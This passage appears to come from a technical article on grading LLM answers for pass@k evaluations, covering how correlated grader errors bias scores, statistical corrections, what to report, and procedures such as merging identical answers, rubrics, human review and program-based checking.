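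Labelling every attempt is often unnecessary. People can stop labelling a question at the first correct attempt for pass@k, or at the first wrong one for pass^k, because later attempts can't change the result. If the model always solves half of the 30 questions and never solves the rest, pass@10 takes 165 labels instead of 300. For estimating average accuracy, those labels are less efficient than labels spread over more questions.

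An evaluator can instead model the clustering explicitly. They estimate the average error rates and their correlation from a few labelled attempts per question, then use the beta-binomial model to calculate how often whole questions pass. This requires fewer labels per question but assumes that errors follow a beta-binomial distribution. Earlier, two other error patterns with the same averages and correlation gave an observed pass@10 of 54.8% and 60.9%. The beta-binomial correction would change these to about 48% and 55%, which is still far better than 28%.

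A poor estimate of the correlation causes a larger error. If a small audit missed the worst questions and gave a correlation of 0.06 instead of 0.5, the corrected pass@10 would be about 35%. Resampling the audited questions and repeating the correction would usually show how uncertain the corrected score is, but not if the audit had found no repeated errors.

### Regression models with grader and question effects

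A regression can estimate the grader's bias and the tested model's performance together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from UK AISI, describe a set of Bayesian regressions that do this. For right-or-wrong grades, the relevant one would be

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + grader + tested model + question + (grader × question).

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. The grader term measures how lenient a grader is overall, and the question term measures how easily answers to a question pass with any grader. The last term, the grader-by-question effect, measures whether a grader is unusually lenient or strict on a particular question, which is how repeated errors would appear. For example, if a grader normally accepts 20% of wrong answers, an effect of +2.8 on one question would raise this to 80% for that question.

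Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated scores from 1 to 10. Two models answer each of four questions 25 times, and human and LLM graders score every answer. The graders appear to disagree strongly on a standard measure of agreement. In the regression, most of this disagreement comes from the humans' consistently higher scores, and there is little sign that particular questions cause it. An evaluator could then adjust for one overall difference instead of investigating each question.

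The regression needs human grades as a reference because, if every LLM grader makes the same mistake on a question, the question term absorbs it and the question looks easier or harder. The version with question effects also has no term for the individual attempt, so it doesn't account for some attempts at a question being right and others wrong. An evaluator studying grading errors could add the human label as a predictor. With many questions and few labels for each, it would also help to draw the grader-by-question effects from a shared distribution, which pulls poorly measured effects towards the average. Dubois and colleagues use this approach for differences between graders.

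### What to report with a graded pass@k

A reader can judge a graded pass@k only if the report includes:

- **Attempts.** The number of attempts per question, the value of k and what counts as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows what happens when software applies the formula to unit tests instead of attempts. Two programs that each passed 40% of their tests got pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%, only because one had fewer tests.
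- **Questions.** The number of questions and an interval that treats the question, or a larger group of related questions, as the unit.
- **The grader.** Its exact version and prompt, and whether it had a reference answer.
- **Error rates.** The false acceptance and false rejection rates on the tested model's own answers, with intervals and the number of labelled attempts and questions.
- **Clustering.** The correlation between grading errors on the same question, or at least how many audited questions had more than one error.
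- **Both scores.** The uncorrected score, then any corrected score with its method and assumptions. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within authorized limits, gives the uncorrected results as its main finding and uses the corrected ones to check how much grading errors could matter.
- **Average accuracy and pass^k.** These help readers notice when pass@k depends on a few isolated acceptances.

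The main result for the example above could be reported as "Pass@10 was 57% (95% interval 47–67%) on 100 questions with ten attempts each. Human labels for all attempts at 30 further questions gave a corrected estimate of 50% (37–64%)."

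## Grading procedures that limit repeated errors

Besides correcting scores afterward, an evaluator can change the grading itself so that fewer mistakes repeat. The evaluator can use a panel of graders, choose a checker by the form of the answer, grade each distinct answer only once, give the grader outside facts and a fixed form to fill in, send doubtful cases to people, or replace the LLM grader with a program.

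### Grading each distinct answer once

If six of ten attempts give the same final answer, the grader has only one real decision to make about all six. The procedure is:

1. Extract the final answer from each attempt.
2. Put it into a standard form. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, turns 0.5, 1/2 and the same fraction written in LaTeX into identical text.
3. Merge the answers that are equal. If two formulas still look different, a program can subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero.
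4. Grade one answer from each group and copy the grade to the rest.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups multiple-choice answers by the chosen option and maths answers by mathematical equality, ignoring the reasoning in both cases. For other text, another LLM can decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but its mistakes affect the groups.

Suppose the reference answer is 12.5 metres per second and ten attempts give three distinct answers:

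| Distinct answer | Attempts | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 metres per second, sometimes written as 45 km/h | 6 | right |
| 12.5 kilometres per hour | 3 | wrong |
| 15 metres per second | 1 | wrong |

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, giving the correct answer six times, one wrong answer three times, and another wrong answer once. Its true average accuracy on the question is 60%. If attempts with the same answer are merged, the grader makes three decisions instead of ten. But accepting the more frequent wrong answer would raise the score to 90%, and rejecting the correct answer would lower it to zero. Without merging, one mistaken decision changes the score by only 10 points.

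If the grader makes independent errors on 5% of its decisions, the expected number of wrong grades is 0.5 with or without merging. Merging raises the variance of that number from 10 × 0.0475 = 0.475 to (6² + 3² + 1²) × 0.0475 = 2.185, a design effect of 4.6, which makes average accuracy noisier. Merging adds no such noise if the grader would have repeated its mistake on all six attempts anyway.

The effort saved can go toward using a more accurate grader. If a person with a 1% error rate graded the three distinct answers, the average number of wrong grades would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The variance would be 46 × 0.0099, or about 0.46, slightly less than that of the original ten grades.

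Merging makes pass@k and pass^k more accurate even with the original grader. In the 100-question example with independent 5% error rates, pass@10 was 70.1% and pass^10 was 29.9%, when both should have been 50%. If the ten correct attempts at each solved question merge into one answer, and the ten wrong attempts at each unsolved question merge into three, pass@10 becomes 54.6% and pass^10 becomes 47.5%. Both are closer to 50% because the grader has one chance to reject a right answer and three chances to accept a wrong one, instead of ten for each.

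**Mistakes in merging.** The merging rule should be strict, because merging a right answer with a wrong one guarantees that one of them gets the wrong grade, while failing to merge two equal answers only adds one decision. *Putnam-AXIOM*'s routine strips words such as "degrees" and "dollars". A routine that also stripped units of speed would group 12.5 metres per second with 12.5 kilometres per hour, and nine of the ten attempts would share a grade. *Putnam-AXIOM*'s routine also treats any timeout or unreadable formula as a mismatch, which can cause a false rejection when it compares an attempt with the reference answer but is harmless when it compares attempts with each other.

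*TinyV* (2025) lists harmless differences that have made rule-based checkers reject correct answers, such as spaces inside a formula or a missing plus sign before infinity. The reference answer must be prepared the same way as the attempts. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that parsing a reference answer directly could alter the expression, so its checker first puts the reference in the same wrapper that models use for their final answers.

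A list of distinct answers with their counts can also reveal gaps in the reference answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. Adding a missing synonym to such a list corrects the grade of every attempt that uses it.

### Copying grades in recent evaluations

*The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, used software to group identically worded answers to the same question for human review, so one reviewer's 272 decisions covered 517 answers.

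*MemStrata* (2026) reused grades when it compared two runs of a question-answering system on 500 questions. It kept an old grade only if the answer was identical byte for byte and the question, reference answer, prompt and grader settings were also unchanged. It reused 467 grades this way and graded the other 33 answers again. Reuse reduces the amount of grading and keeps the grader's randomness from looking like a change in the system. It also carries old mistakes into the new score and doesn't measure how often the grader would grade the same answer differently.

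Copying human corrections can distort a comparison if people have reviewed only one side of it. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) compared answers a model wrote from summaries with answers it wrote after the researchers restored some of the context. Each summary-based answer appeared in several comparisons. Copying its human grade to all of them made six more comparisons favour restoring context, but the answers written with restored context in those six still had only automatic grades.

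In the same study, several grades depended on one judgement. In five answers to one question, the model reported finding nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The automatic grader accepted all five. Whether such an answer deserves credit is debatable, but an evaluator can decide once and apply the decision to all five.

### Clusters of students' answers

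Researchers worked on the same problem for teachers of large classes before LLM graders existed. For *Powergrading* (2013), Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende collected answers from 698 people to each of ten questions from the US citizenship exam. They trained a non-LLM classifier to judge, from features such as shared words and similar spelling, whether two answers belong together. A program then sorted the answers to each question into ten clusters with five subclusters each. A teacher can mark a whole cluster as correct, then reverse the grade of any subcluster that doesn't fit.

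The program used an answer key to mark some clusters itself. After a simulated teacher took three more actions, an average of about 30 actions remained per question, compared with 698 if each answer were graded separately. Basu and colleagues' method left 61% fewer actions than a standard method that groups answers by topic. These savings are somewhat optimistic because the simulated teacher always chose the most useful next action, which a real teacher can't know in advance. The savings also varied widely by question. One or two actions remained for the question about the name of the first ten amendments, while between 80 and 145 remained for the question about what the Declaration of Independence did, depending on which human grader set the standard.

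The study also shows the trade-off between strict and loose merging. About 40% of answers had no exact match among the others, but only 2–3% had no match under the trained measure. However, that measure accepted "speaker of the senate" when the correct answer was "speaker of the house". Human graders also differed on the Declaration question, where two each accepted 587 answers and the third accepted 492. A teacher who grades whole clusters applies one interpretation to many answers at once.

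In *Divide and Correct*, Brooks, Basu and colleagues (2014) found that 25 teachers graded substantially faster and gave more feedback with clustered answers than with an unclustered list. However, *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring* found that clustering worked mainly for very short answers and poorly for answers several sentences long. People can improve the clusters by specifying beforehand which pairs of answers belong together. *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring* used this and other guidance to raise kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.504 to 0.566.

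Modern embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that a program can measure similarity, have not solved the problem. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) evaluated nine of them on 992 exam solutions from ETH Zurich. The best rank correlation between text similarity and human-score similarity was 0.198. Even in the best clusters, scores typically spanned about seven points.

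Embeddings are a poor basis for copying grades from one attempt to another, and a small experiment by Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer suggests why. They wrote five correct statements about the work done by an ideal heat engine, and three flawed copies of each. One copy replaced "absolute temperatures" with temperatures in degrees Celsius. The embeddings placed each correct statement near its own flawed copies instead of near the other correct statements. An evaluator who grouped attempts by embedding and copied one grade across each group would therefore give right and wrong near-duplicates the same grade. Embeddings may still help people organize their reading.

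### Outside facts and a fixed form

Merging doesn't help if the grader then rejects a correct distinct answer. With open-ended questions, this often happens because the list of reference answers is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, the exact-match checker wrongly rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and made no other errors. These false rejections reversed a comparison.

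Two models answered factual questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these raw probabilities with the alternatives that best fit the exact-match grades, which were mostly recalibrated versions of the same probabilities. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the grade (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The alternatives scored 0.239 better than the raw probabilities when measured against the exact-match grades, but 0.103 worse when measured against human grades of the same answers.

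Every false rejection favours the less confident method, so these grading errors add up instead of cancelling. For one correct answer, the raw probability was 1.00 and the recalibrated one was 0.72. If the answer is graded correctly, their squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the raw probability scores better. If it is falsely rejected, the squared errors are 1 and 0.52, so the recalibrated one scores better. On a second set of questions, the human grades again favoured the raw probabilities, but by only 0.017, which could be chance. A comparison between two tested models could be biased in a similar way if the checker rejects one model's usual phrasing more often than the other's.

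The researchers' alternative, FactForm, works in three steps:

1. An LLM searches Wikipedia using only the question, and condenses what it finds into a short note.
2. The LLM grader receives the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. The fields cover whether the answer commits to one thing, whether it matches a reference, whether the note supports it, what the grader itself knows, and whether the answer contains a relevant falsehood.
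3. A program converts the form into a score from 0 to 1. A reference match gets full marks. Otherwise the note normally decides, and the grader's own knowledge counts only if the note is silent. A relevant falsehood cuts the form's score to a quarter. The grader's own estimate of the probability that the answer is correct makes up the last 10% of the final score.

The test used 998 new answers, and people labelled 400 of them:

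| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average marks lost by right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| LLM grader with references only | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

FactForm's average across the two kinds of error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the ordinary LLM grader. Removing the note raised FactForm's average error to 0.087, and removing the form raised it to 0.092, so both parts helped. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, four times as much as an ordinary LLM grader. It was less accurate than the ordinary grader on answers that the dataset's own labels marked correct, so the extra cost may be wasted when references are complete. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's average error was no lower than the other graders'.

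A grader with a lower average error can still make pass@k less accurate. If the scores for wrong answers were false acceptance rates and errors were independent, a question that the model never solves would have a 53% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with FactForm, compared with 24% with the ordinary grader. FactForm should reduce repeated false rejections caused by incomplete references, but it uses the same note for every answer to a question, so a wrong note could cause grading errors on all ten attempts. The study graded only one answer per question, so it did not measure how often errors repeat across attempts.

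### Rubrics, and sending doubtful answers to people

A rubric tells the grader what each grade requires. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade school science answers using a rubric and a reference answer. With two grades, right and wrong, it agreed with the human labels on 76% of answers (kappa 0.51). With five grades, such as "partially correct" and "irrelevant", agreement fell to 57% (kappa 0.34). The grader was generally too lenient and often confused "partially correct" with "correct". The study did not test the grader without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether the rubric itself helped. The results suggest using as few grades as the evaluation needs.

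Deng and colleagues also graded every answer ten times and deferred it to a person if too few of the runs agreed. For right-or-wrong grades, the results at the loosest and strictest thresholds were:

| Agreement required | Answers the LLM graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Judging by the figures, the grader appears to have been wrong on about half of the extra answers deferred at the strict threshold, so disagreement is a useful warning. But with ten runs, 95% agreement requires a unanimous verdict, and nearly a fifth of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. About 73% of the errors that escaped review at the loose threshold also escaped it at the strict one. Unanimous mistakes also escaped review in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*. With five grades, the strict threshold deferred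 46% of the answers, and accuracy on the rest was still only 64.1%.

Another option is to use the AI's grade to decide which answers people review. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting an AI grader's full marks and having people handle partially correct or ambiguous answers. If people also read every rejected answer, they will catch false rejections, even those the grader makes consistently. But they would not read repeated false acceptances, which is a serious weakness when the score is pass@k.

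Merging reduces the work required for either kind of deferral. In the ten-attempt example, ten runs on each distinct answer would take 30 calls instead of 100, and a person would read at most three answers.

### Replacing the LLM grader with a program

When a program can test the result, it removes the errors an LLM makes when reading an answer. Fetanat's LLM grader often approved programs that couldn't run. But the tests in that study rejected correct functions with unexpected names, often on all 128 attempts, so a program's errors may be more clustered than an LLM's. But they are usually easier to trace, and an evaluator can fix the test and rerun it on every saved attempt.

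Mathematical proofs can be graded by an LLM or checked by a program. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes LLM graders that reject valid proofs for skipping routine steps or for using an unfamiliar but equivalent definition. In one example, the grader rejected a proof for building a standard collection of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both produce the same collection. That grader might reject every attempt by a model that tends to use closed intervals. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each logical step by program, would accept either construction if the proof established that they are equivalent. However, the tested model then has to write its proof in a formal language, which is a different and often harder task. If the formal statement misrepresents the question, Lean will check every attempt against the wrong statement.

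A program and an LLM can also be used to check each other's grades. MathArena, the evaluation platform that *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes, used a rule-based parser to compare final answers with the reference, and asked the tested model to restate any answer the parser couldn't read. An LLM also graded the answers, and people reviewed every disagreement, fewer than 1% of answers. This catches most errors that only one of the two graders makes and requires little human work, but a wrong reference answer would cause errors in both. In August 2026, MathArena replaced the parser with an LLM-based one, which it considers more robust, though two LLM-based graders may make more of the same mistakes.

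### Matching the procedure to the cause

The best procedure depends on why the errors repeat:

| Cause of the repeated errors | Most direct remedy | Main cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The grader misreads a harmless format | Standard form and strict merging | The routine may erase a difference that matters |
| The reference list omits valid answers | Add frequent valid answers, or supply outside facts | A wrong fact affects every attempt |
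| The boundary between grades is unclear | A rubric with few grades, and human review of borderline answers | Human time, and one reviewer's interpretation |
| A plausible wrong answer fools LLM graders | Execution or formal checking, or human review of each distinct answer | Many tasks have no reliable test |
| The reference answer or test is wrong | Repair it and regrade every attempt | Someone has to examine the question itself |

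When human time is short, group size is a good guide to which answers to check first. In the ten-attempt example, a grading error on the most common answer would change that question's average accuracy by 60 points, compared with 10 points for the rarest.
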